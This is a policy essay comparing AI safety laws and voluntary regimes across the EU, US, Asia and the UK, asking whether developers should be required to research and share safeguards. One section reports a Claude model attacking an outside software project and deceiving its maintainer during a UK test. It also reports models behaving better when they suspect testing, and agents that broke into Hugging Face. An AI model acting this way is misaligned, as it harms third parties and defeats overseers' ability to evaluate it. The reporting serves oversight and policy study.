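Signatories of the Code meet in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the Taskforce's purpose is the coherent application of the Code. This makes it the most natural place in the EU system for Alder to ask Cedar about filters, and the presence of an official could reassure their antitrust lawyers. The Taskforce met on January 30, March 13, March 27 and July 17, 2026.

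At the July meeting, the AI Office presented one method in some detail, in which developers analyze how people use a model after its release and use the results in their risk assessments, as CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports. Alder could use this method to replace its guess that 200 people a year seriously try to get help with a nerve agent. If it estimated 600 from its logs, its risk estimate would rise from one attack every six years to about one every two. The method can show that a safeguard is inadequate, but it doesn't provide a better one.

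The July meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses in safety frameworks, which let a developer relax its approach if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. The argument is that people who want to misuse AI would use the competitor's model anyway, so another unsafe model adds little risk. The AI Office said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

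The argument depends heavily on what people do after a refusal. Suppose Birch has already released a model whose filter misses 4 percent of weapon requests, and Alder wants to release one with the same miss rate. If each of the 200 people tries only one of the two models, the estimate stays at 0.16 attacks a year. If everyone whom Birch's model refuses then tries Alder's, and the filters fail independently, 7.84 percent get through one or the other, and Alder's release nearly doubles the estimate to 0.31 attacks a year. Alder would need to know which case is closer to the truth before relying on its clause.

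These clauses also weaken the "invent or stop" condition, because they let a company go ahead when a rival has been careless.

Neither that account nor CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* mentions a decision on safety or an exchange of safeguards between companies. The second half of the meeting covered copyright and web crawlers and ended with a discussion of how to organize future meetings.

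The Taskforce's discussions could still lead to new obligations. The AI Office can issue guidance and will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review is due by July 2027. However, developers would have to sign the updated text, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time.

### How Measure 2.1 turns a warning into work

Measure 2.1 of the Code's safety chapter is the main link between expert advice and a developer's duties. It requires signatories to take account of risk information from the AI Office, the Panel and endorsed initiatives, whether sent to them directly or released publicly.

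Suppose the Panel announces that people can get past weapon filters by sending requests as voice recordings, and Alder has tested only written requests. Alder must consider whether voice recordings create a systemic risk from its own model. If they do, it has to test for that risk, estimate it and decide whether it is acceptable. If Alder's filter misses half of all spoken weapon requests, Alder will have to find a better filter, turn off voice input or restrict the model in some other way. The Panel's announcement may well lead Alder to do research that the Panel hasn't ordered.

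Alder could also read the announcement and conclude, with reasons, that it doesn't apply, because taking information into account doesn't mean agreeing with it. A company that hasn't signed the Code isn't bound by Measure 2.1, although ignoring a public warning from the Panel would look bad.

The measure covers identifying risks, so it wouldn't require Alder to adopt a safeguard the Panel recommended. But a published recommendation could change what counts as the state of the art, and Alder's old filter might then no longer be "appropriate". An expert body with no power to set the legal standard could therefore raise it for every signatory by publishing a good method.

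### Institutes that test models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In August 2024, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on methods of reducing risk, which is unusual among arrangements between governments and developers.

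The center needs no agreement to test models with downloadable weights, such as the DeepSeek models in the evaluation it published in September 2025. It does need permission to test closed models, which are usually the most capable.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. The November 2023 policy paper that introduced it as the AI Safety Institute states that it is not a regulator. Developers give it models by agreement, and no British law requires them to. It publishes research and free testing software called Inspect, which developers and other institutes can use. It also funds research that no law requires. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers.

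Both institutes have helped Anthropic improve the classifiers that screen its models' conversations for dangerous material. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes how the institutes' testers found several ways past the classifiers, and how Anthropic fixed these weaknesses and restructured part of the system. It also describes in general terms what made the collaboration work, including early access to prototypes and frequent contact between the teams. Another developer could learn from this how to work with testers, but much less about how to build a classifier.

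The institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members, including Japan, South Korea, Kenya and the European Commission, run joint tests and compare their methods. The network has no power over developers, but its shared tests would make it easier to compare Cedar's 0.4 percent with a competitor's figure. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, as the American and British institutes had already done. The Code's Measure 2.1 still uses the former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

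### A Claude model in a British test

In July 2026 the UK institute ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real outside software project and deceived its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In October 2026 it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

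The institute could learn about the attack because it was running the test. It could investigate because Anthropic had given it access to the model, which the law didn't require. Other developers and the public could read the findings in October, three months after the event, because the institute and Anthropic both chose to publish.

The reporting laws would probably have produced very little information. In the EU, an event without harm is very unlikely to count as a serious incident. The three state laws cover only deception of the model's own developer, and here the model deceived a stranger. The Commission's later questions to Anthropic covered all instances in which models breached containment. Anthropic could argue that a model with permitted internet access had no containment to breach, but that would be a risky way to read a regulator's question.

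The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A developer that had planned to use such a notice as a mitigation now knows that it failed on at least one very capable model, and can look for another. None of the four regimes would have required an incident report to include an experiment like this.

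The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but these models more often said they were being tested, and a model may behave better just because it suspects a test. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model attacks in 20 percent of runs when it suspects nothing and in 2 percent when it suspects a test. If its suspicion rises from a fifth of runs to three-fifths, its measured attack rate falls from 16.4 percent to 9.2 percent, although it is just as dangerous as before when it believes a situation is real. Other developers therefore shouldn't simply copy whatever Anthropic changed between the two generations of models.

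The Code's measures on near misses and on reviewing research give signatories some duty to use this information. OpenAI and Google would therefore struggle to justify ignoring the report, even if the AI Office has not endorsed the institute under Measure 2.1.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members, appointed by the Assembly, write annual reports on non-military AI and shorter briefs on emerging issues. The annual reports are meant to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The UN doesn't review or approve the findings. The panel has no right to test models or see companies' documents.

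On September 21, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity failed, and adds that safeguards aren't keeping up with what models can do. It worries more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It suggests adapting incident reporting and layered safeguards from aviation and medicine, but says AI will need new safeguards too.

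The brief came out before the EU's Scientific Panel held its special meeting on the subject, and anyone can read it. Its speed and openness are advantages over a confidential file in Brussels. However, the panel could use only what others disclosed or agreed to tell it. It can tell every developer that safeguards need to improve, but if OpenAI kept the details of a fix to itself, the panel could not get them.

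### What advice can achieve

These bodies are best at pooling findings and setting common standards. An institute that tests five companies' filters on the same thousand requests can tell each company how it compares with the others, and can publish the best score without naming anyone. Alder's managers couldn't dismiss that score as the result of an easier test, as they could a score Cedar published itself.

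But the institute couldn't tell Alder how the best filter works unless the filter's owner agreed. Panel members have signed confidentiality declarations, and institutes must follow the terms on which they got access to closed models. None of these bodies can order Cedar to study why its filter fails in Finnish. An institute can do that research itself if Cedar gives it access, or pay a university to do it, which may be better for everyone else because the results are easier to publish. Public money can partly substitute for a duty to do research, but £15 million is little compared with what frontier developers spend.

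There is a good case for keeping the institutes advisory. The July test depended on a company lending a model with its cyber safeguards off, and the result was embarrassing. Developers would be much more reluctant to do this for a body that could fine them for what the test revealed. Researchers can also say openly that they don't know what a result means, whereas an enforcement agency has to build a case. It also seems right that members of the EU's Scientific Panel can't penalize companies themselves, because they have other jobs, some at organizations that evaluate AI models.

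The drawback is that access depends on the developer's goodwill. A developer may delay or withhold its next model from an institute that publishes too many unflattering reports, and the institute could soften its findings to prevent that. Voluntary disclosure can also be insufficient, as in the incidents of summer 2026, when the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered didn't satisfy the AI Office. According to an open letter described by Uuk, the EU's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories ask for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

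The EU's arrangement relies less on developers' goodwill than the British or American one. The Panel's experts decide which questions are worth asking, and the Commission puts them to developers, whom it can fine. Because the Panel is only advisory, this works only if the Commission follows its advice and the Act covers the conduct in question. The arrangement's weakness is that the answers go to the AI Office, and no rule requires the Office to share what it learns.

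## How the rules compare across countries

The EU's AI Office can demand answers from a company and fine it for refusing. Few other governments can do that to a frontier developer, and some of those that can are limited to small fines. South Korea, Japan and China all have laws that deal with AI safety. Britain has no general AI law, and the main US federal rules are still bills. Nearly all of these texts mention research, cooperation or risk reduction, but the duty to carry it out often falls on the government rather than the developer.

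### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026 (translated by CSET as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Article 32 contains the safety duties for "high-performance" AI, which the enforcement decree defines mainly as systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California.

Developers of such systems may have to follow a plan for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The law also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds that the duty falls on the company that trained the model, although another company can become responsible if it fine-tunes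 the model enough to change its risks.

Like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, Korea's law requires a developer to reduce risk but not to look for new ways of doing so. It also has no counterpart to the EU Code's rule against proceeding with a model whose risks are unacceptable. The "invent or stop" argument therefore has little legal basis in Korea, unless the ministry orders a company to suspend its service.

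South Korea's reporting duty is quite strict as written. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a September 2025 draft notice gave developers seven days to report a serious incident and one month to report a material change or a new risk, on top of yearly reports. If the final deadlines are the same, Birch's deadline for reporting its user's gas attack would be eight days earlier in South Korea than in California.

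In South Korea, businesses that use "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and drinking water, must post their risk mitigation plans on their websites, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains. That duty depends on what a system does, not on how much computing power went into it. Cedar could therefore train the most capable model in the world without having to publish anything under this rule, even though a hospital software company with a much weaker model would have to post its plan. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* says Article 35 also requires high-impact businesses to "endeavor" to assess effects on fundamental rights beforehand, which means a company that tried and gave up could claim to have complied.

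Korean legislators assigned safety research to the state. CSET notes that the Act establishes an AI safety research institute, and Article 13, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version, covers public support for developing AI technology and using it safely. The institute has no product to protect, so it could share what it learns with every developer. However, the duties on developers don't guarantee that it will see their best safeguards.

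South Korea's fines are small for a large developer. A company that ignores a corrective order from the ministry risks a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue earns that in about a minute. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend the fines for a time. The grace period lasts at least a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*, so the first fine can't come before late January 2027.

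Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, calls the law "largely an empty shell". That seems right about deterrence but a bit harsh about the information the ministry will get. Whatever the fine is, a developer with many Korean customers won't want to defy a ministry that can order it to suspend its service. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model anywhere met the computing threshold. That is almost certainly no longer true, so the ministry should soon receive real reports.

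### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act took effect in stages between June and September 2025. Its main purpose is to get more people to develop and use AI. Article 7 requires companies that build AI products or use AI in their business to cooperate with measures that national and local governments take under the Act. If officials ask Cedar how its filter works, Cedar has a legal duty to help them. But the Act has no penalties, so the duty is not binding in the sense used here.

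Japan's law also gives the government duties, which are more unusual than those it gives companies. Article 16 requires the government to analyze cases in which people used AI for wrongful purposes or in inappropriate ways and violated others' rights, consider countermeasures, and use the results to give companies guidance, advice and information. California sends its annual summary only to the legislature and the governor, and the EU's AI Office may issue warnings but does not have to.

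Suppose Birch's user had released the gas in Osaka. The government could study how the user got past the filter, work out a fix with outside experts, and send it to Alder and Cedar. Getting started would be the difficulty, because the Act doesn't require Birch to report anything. The police would have the user's laptop, but the logs that show why the filter failed are on Birch's servers.

Birch might hand them over anyway, because Japanese ministries have long steered industries through informal guidance, and a company that refuses may find the ministry less willing to help it later. It's less clear that this pressure works on a California company with a small sales office in Tokyo.

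### China

China has no general AI statute either. Its main binding rules for chatbot developers are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or in-house use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

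Article 14 contains something like a duty to repair safeguards. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem with measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. If Alder offered its chatbot in Shanghai and the chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, Alder would have to do all of this. It could still copy the fix from someone else, and the authorities have no duty to pass the fix on. "Illegal content" in China includes a lot of political speech, so much of the filtering that companies do because of Article 14 is unrelated to weapons.

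Under Article 19, officials who inspect a service can make the company explain its training data, labeling rules and how its algorithm works, and they must keep trade secrets confidential. Under Article 5, the state supports cooperation between companies, universities and industry bodies on preventing risks but does not require it.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, is the first national statute in this area to address AI. Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article places no duties on developers. The amendments also raised some fines for ordinary cybersecurity failures, which apply to AI companies as they do to others.

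The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and China's cybersecurity emergency center released in September 2025, is much more detailed. It matches kinds of risk, including loss of control, with technical countermeasures and calls for sharing information about threats. It is guidance, so ignoring it isn't an offense. It may still matter, because officials can build its recommendations into the technical standards they use to assess a service.

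### The United Kingdom

No British statute sets duties specifically for frontier developers, but general laws on data protection and product safety apply to them. The state pays for the AI Security Institute's voluntary tests and research grants.

A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A developer in London can therefore expect a binding duty at some point, but without a bill it can't yet tell whether that duty will include research.

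### The federal position in the United States

The Trump administration treats safety research as a task for the government too. CSIS notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends investing in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs", though few details have emerged about how this will be done. Developers take part voluntarily. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the companies that let CAISI, the federal testing center, evaluate their models before release.

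The US administration has been firmer with the states than with developers. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal money for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and similar state laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

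The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models blocked non-US citizens from using them. Such controls limit who can use a model but don't make it safer for the people who still can.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced on July 23. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill grew out of its sponsors' broader June draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in the next few weeks, someone will have to reintroduce it in January.

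The bill uses California's 10^26 threshold but sorts companies by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. A startup that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion would count as large under the bill, but most of SB 53's duties would not apply to it until its revenue passed $500 million a year.

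Large developers would publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and send the government summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt, so Alder would have had to report the March 2027 theft by about March 6, a month before the first state deadline. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a report that arrives 30 days late could cost $30 million.

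The bill does not require developers to research new safeguards or share them with competitors, but four of its provisions would affect whether better safeguards appear and spread.

A framework must explain how the company incorporates widely accepted best practices for mitigating risk. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements and review them every year. If Cedar published its filter and the industry adopted it, Alder would come under pressure to copy it, but a filter kept secret could never become widely accepted. Widely accepted practice is a lower standard than the EU Code's "state of the art".

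**Outside assessors.** A very large developer must hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's mitigations are good enough, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization sees unredacted material and recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about them. The organization can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected or if its methods become obsolete. The assessor, not the developer, therefore has a kind of research duty to keep its tests up to date.

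One organization could assess both Alder and Cedar. Its staff would then know that a tenfold better filter exists when they write Alder's report, and that would probably affect their recommendations. But if Cedar imposed confidentiality terms to protect its trade secrets, they couldn't tell Alder how to build the filter.

**Redactions.** The FRONTIER Act would let a company redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms" as well as everything SB 53 lets it redact. Cedar could black out the description of its filter because it is a safeguard, without having to argue that it is a trade secret. The government's annual report would also have to leave out such mechanisms. The under secretary would get the unredacted text, which California does not receive under SB 53, so the regulator would learn more under the bill, but other developers may well learn less.

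**Emergency orders.** The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. An order may apply only while specified safeguards are missing, and it must describe any corrective action that would end the danger. If the secretary barred Alder from selling its model until the weapon filter missed fewer than 1 percent of requests, Alder would have to develop such a filter, buy one, or keep the model off the market. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million a day. This is another "invent or stop" rule, but an official sets the limit, whereas in the EU version the company does.

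The bill would also override state law. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, but section 9 has no end date.

The FRONTIER Act's wording covers any disclosure "to any State, member of the public, or other person" about how a developer mitigates catastrophic risks, which includes disclosure to a competitor. If California passed a law requiring Cedar to give its filter to Alder, the Act would very likely override it. A state law requiring companies to spend a tenth of their research hours on safety might survive, because that is not a disclosure, an audit, or an incident report. I doubt the sponsors had either case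 in mind, but courts would go by the text.

The broader June draft contained more on sharing and public research. It would have required AI companies to give open-source software developers access to advanced models that can find and fix security flaws, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. This is a duty to share a protective tool with outsiders, but it does not cover sharing with rival AI developers or sharing methods for making AI models safer. The draft would also have directed federal agencies to build AI security testbeds with national laboratories and companies, and it would have written CAISI into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill contains none of this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the June draft was the best federal safety framework so far but still judged it harmful on balance because it would have removed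 so many state laws.

### Anthropic's draft, a ban and Massachusetts

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why critics thought that power would be hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm from blocking the model.

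Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires outside evaluation, but evaluators could certify themselves. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. No published account of the draft describes a duty to research safeguards or share them.

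Anthropic's leaked draft bill would displace the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim reports that the company's head of federal affairs admitted the language on state laws was "not precise enough". The draft has less standing than an introduced bill because no member of Congress has to take it up, although one of the companies it would regulate wrote it.

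Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill hasn't become law. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

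A ban gives a company no reason to invent a safeguard for the banned model, because even a perfect one wouldn't make the model legal. The EU Code's stop condition, by contrast, lifts as soon as the risk is acceptable. Public accounts of the bill mention no duty to share safeguards and no clause overriding state laws. If developers had to pause, they might move researchers to safety work or lay them off.

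Massachusetts is considering the most frequent outside checks. A state Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. That would be three assessments a year, compared with at least two under the FRONTIER Act and one audit in Illinois. CSIS's comparison, which runs through June 2026, describes the state's S. 2630 as leaving outside evaluation optional, so the requirement is probably in a later version or a separate bill. The proposal concerns measuring risk, and section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would forbid state rules of this kind on outside assessment.

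### What governments plan to tell each other

Governments, as well as companies, could pass on warnings. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

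Each government can only share what it knows over the channel. American developers have no general duty to report incidents to the federal government. On March 4, 2027, the day after Alder discovers the theft, it doesn't owe any state a report either, so the person in Washington who answers the line to Beijing might know nothing about it. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would largely fix this. China's generative AI rules cover services for the public, so they may not cover a laboratory accident with an unreleased model.

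Britain wants a broader agreement and will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If the text follows that list, it will cover dangers and accidents. Countries could reasonably add an exchange of fixes, because a government that hears only about a new attack has to wait for its own developers to work out a defense.

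Many countries would have little risk information to share with others. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined 24 countries. They found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They also found clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. They used public information up to August 2026, so their findings wouldn't reflect confidential arrangements between agencies.

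### The rules side by side

The table covers rules in force or due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but not bills. "Publish" means publishing how the company handles severe risks from its most capable models. "State task" means the law or official policy gives the work to the government.

| | Duty to research | Report to regulator | Publish | Share with other developers | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
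| EU | Voluntary (encouraged by the Code) | Binding | Voluntary (through the Code) | Voluntary | Binding: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| US, federal | State task | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | No statute |
| California, New York, Illinois | Absent | Binding | Binding | Voluntary | Binding: up to $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | January 2026; January 2027 in New York and Illinois |
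| South Korea | State task | Binding | Absent (binding for high-impact uses) | Absent | Binding: up to 30 million won, suspended for now | January 2026 |
| Japan | State task | Voluntary (duty to cooperate, no penalty) | Absent | State task (advice to companies) | Absent | June to September 2025 |
| China | State task | Binding | Absent | Voluntary | Binding: suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | August 2023; Cybersecurity Law changes January 2026 |
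| UK | State task | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | No statute |

No entry in the columns for research and for sharing with other developers contains the word "binding". The EU's research entry slightly understates the requirement because it omits the "invent or stop" condition.

### One filter in every market

Suppose these rules are unchanged in March 2027, when Cedar finishes its better filter. By then, Cedar sells in all of these places, including China, and it adds the filter to a new model.

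Cedar describes the filter to the EU's AI Office in its model report. It publishes an outline for California, New York and Illinois and redacts the rest. It mentions the filter in its report to the Korean ministry, within a month if the final rules kept the draft deadlines and the filter counts as a material change. In China it has to cover the new model's safeguards in a security assessment, and officials may ask how the algorithm works. The British and American institutes learn about the filter if Cedar lets them test it.

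By summer, officials in Brussels, Seoul and Beijing could each have a file on Cedar's filter, while Alder has only the outline on Cedar's website. Only Japan gives its government the job of advising other companies, but the government depends on Cedar to volunteer the details. Article 16 of the Japanese law also starts from cases in which something went wrong, and a filter that works well doesn't produce any.

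Cedar's lawyers may also have to stop some of the sharing. Suppose Cedar's engineers in Shanghai discover, while building the filter, why everyone's older filters fail. Chinese rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report security vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid giving unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a clever way of phrasing a request counts as a vulnerability in a "network product". If it does, the engineers could tell Alder about a flaw in Alder's own filter, but they could not send one message warning the other members of the Frontier Model Forum about flaws in theirs.

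Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organization would examine the filter, and the under secretary would receive an unredacted description of it. Alder would still have only the public outline, which might be shorter than it is now.

### Why the rules differ

The rules differ partly because of where the developers are based. Most of the companies covered by the EU's heaviest duties are American, so the EU can be strict without burdening many European firms. The US government wants American companies to beat China's, so it has to worry about slowing them down. South Korea and Japan are trying to attract AI investment and build up their own developers, and each wrote that aim into the same statute as its safety rules. Governments in that position will find it easier to promise public research than to require companies to do their own.

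The rules also address different harms. American bills define harm by the deaths and financial losses from a single disaster. China's chatbot rules deal mainly with what the public reads, so they apply to public services and not to laboratories. Korea's high-impact rules protect patients and job applicants. A duty to share a weapon filter would best fit the American focus on disasters, but the American proposals are the ones that let companies redact it.

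Some of the differences are hard to see because the texts use the same words, such as "mitigate". The EU, South Korea and California all expect a developer to mitigate severe risks. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine for failing to do so is $300 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. In California, the company breaks the law by departing from its own framework, not by mitigating badly.

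Both Japan and China require companies to "cooperate" with the authorities. Japan's requirement is close to a request, while Chinese officials can have a company's service suspended if it doesn't cooperate. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so what an English translation calls a "safety assessment" may be a check for forbidden political content.

Even the figure of 50 casualties has different legal effects. In SB 53, it defines the risk that a company must plan for. In the FRONTIER Act, it is also the threshold at which an official can order a model off the market, and in Anthropic's draft, the threshold at which an official can ask a judge for such an order.

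## Whether the law should require more

The argument for going beyond the laws in force, with a stronger duty to research safeguards and share them, has four premises:

1. Knowledge about reducing AI risks benefits many companies and the public, but the developer that produces it pays the whole cost.
2. Developers therefore produce and share too little of it.
3. A legal duty would make them produce and share more that is useful.
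4. The benefits of the duty would exceed its costs.

### Who pays for a filter and who benefits

Suppose Alder and Cedar are the only two developers. A better weapon filter would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of them $8 million in lawsuits, bad publicity and trouble with regulators. A company that paid the full cost would lose $2 million, so neither would do it. If they split the cost, each would gain $3 million.

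That calculation leaves out the people the filter protects. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged users and the public most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch gives the responsible parties the wrong incentives. The ratings are only opinions, but the mechanism is familiar from factories that pollute rivers, where a company counts the harm it does to others only as far as someone can make it pay.

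One objection is that much of what a developer learns is useful only to itself. A filter that works on Cedar's model may fail on Alder's. If Cedar's filter were worth only $1 million to Alder, the two companies would spend $10 million to gain $9 million, and they would be right not to spend the money.

Some methods, though, do seem to work outside the setting where they were developed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic valued each other's methods for detecting distillation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which training methods that reduced bad behavior in small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence of transfer between model sizes, not between companies, but it makes it less likely that every fix works only on the model it was developed for.

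The premise can also fail if customers reward safety. Suppose banks and hospitals prefer the chatbot with the better filter, which brings Cedar another $4 million. Cedar would then gain $12 million from a filter that costs $10 million to develop, and would develop it without any law. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* reports that the company's emphasis on safety is helping its business. But customers can only reward what they notice. A bank will notice if a chatbot leaks its data, whereas hardly any customer can tell a filter that misses 4 percent of weapon requests from one that misses 0.4 percent.

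### Why Cedar keeps the filter

Once Cedar has the filter, it would lose $3 million by giving up its lead if it shared the filter with Alder, and Alder would gain $8 million. Together the companies would gain $5 million, but Cedar would lose money, so it keeps the filter.

Customers who reward safety got Cedar to do the research, but they also give it a stronger reason to keep the result secret. If the better filter brings Cedar an extra $4 million only while Alder lacks it, sharing costs Cedar $7 million instead of $3 million.

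Alder could offer to buy a license from Cedar. Both companies would gain at any price between $3 million and $8 million. At $6 million, the research itself would be worthwhile for Cedar, which would spend $10 million, save $8 million, lose $3 million of its lead and receive $6 million, leaving it $1 million ahead. If companies could easily make such deals, there would be little need for a law.

Two problems make a deal difficult. First, Cedar has already spent the $10 million by the time they negotiate. Alder can offer $4 million, and Cedar should accept because that is more than the $3 million it loses by sharing. But Cedar still loses $1 million on the whole project, so it won't start if it foresees this. Second, Alder can't judge what the filter is worth until it knows how the filter works, and then it may no longer need to pay. Patents solve this second problem for many inventions by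 protecting an idea after its owner reveals it. They work badly for a weapon filter, because publishing the patent would also reveal to attackers how the filter works.

### How much safety research there is

If developers do too little research on mitigating AI risks, figures on research output should reflect it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were on safety, though that number is now out of date.

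| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at ten major conferences | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |
| Safety papers at leading AI conferences, broader definition | About 9% (2022) | About 12% (2025) |
| Safety work as a share of Anthropic's research computing | No figure | About 6% (one week in July 2026) |

The first row comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to sort 69,290 papers by title and abstract. It defines safety as aligning, understanding and securing highly capable systems, and counts ethics and ordinary reliability separately. The second row comes from *Brainrot* (2026), which counted more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022.

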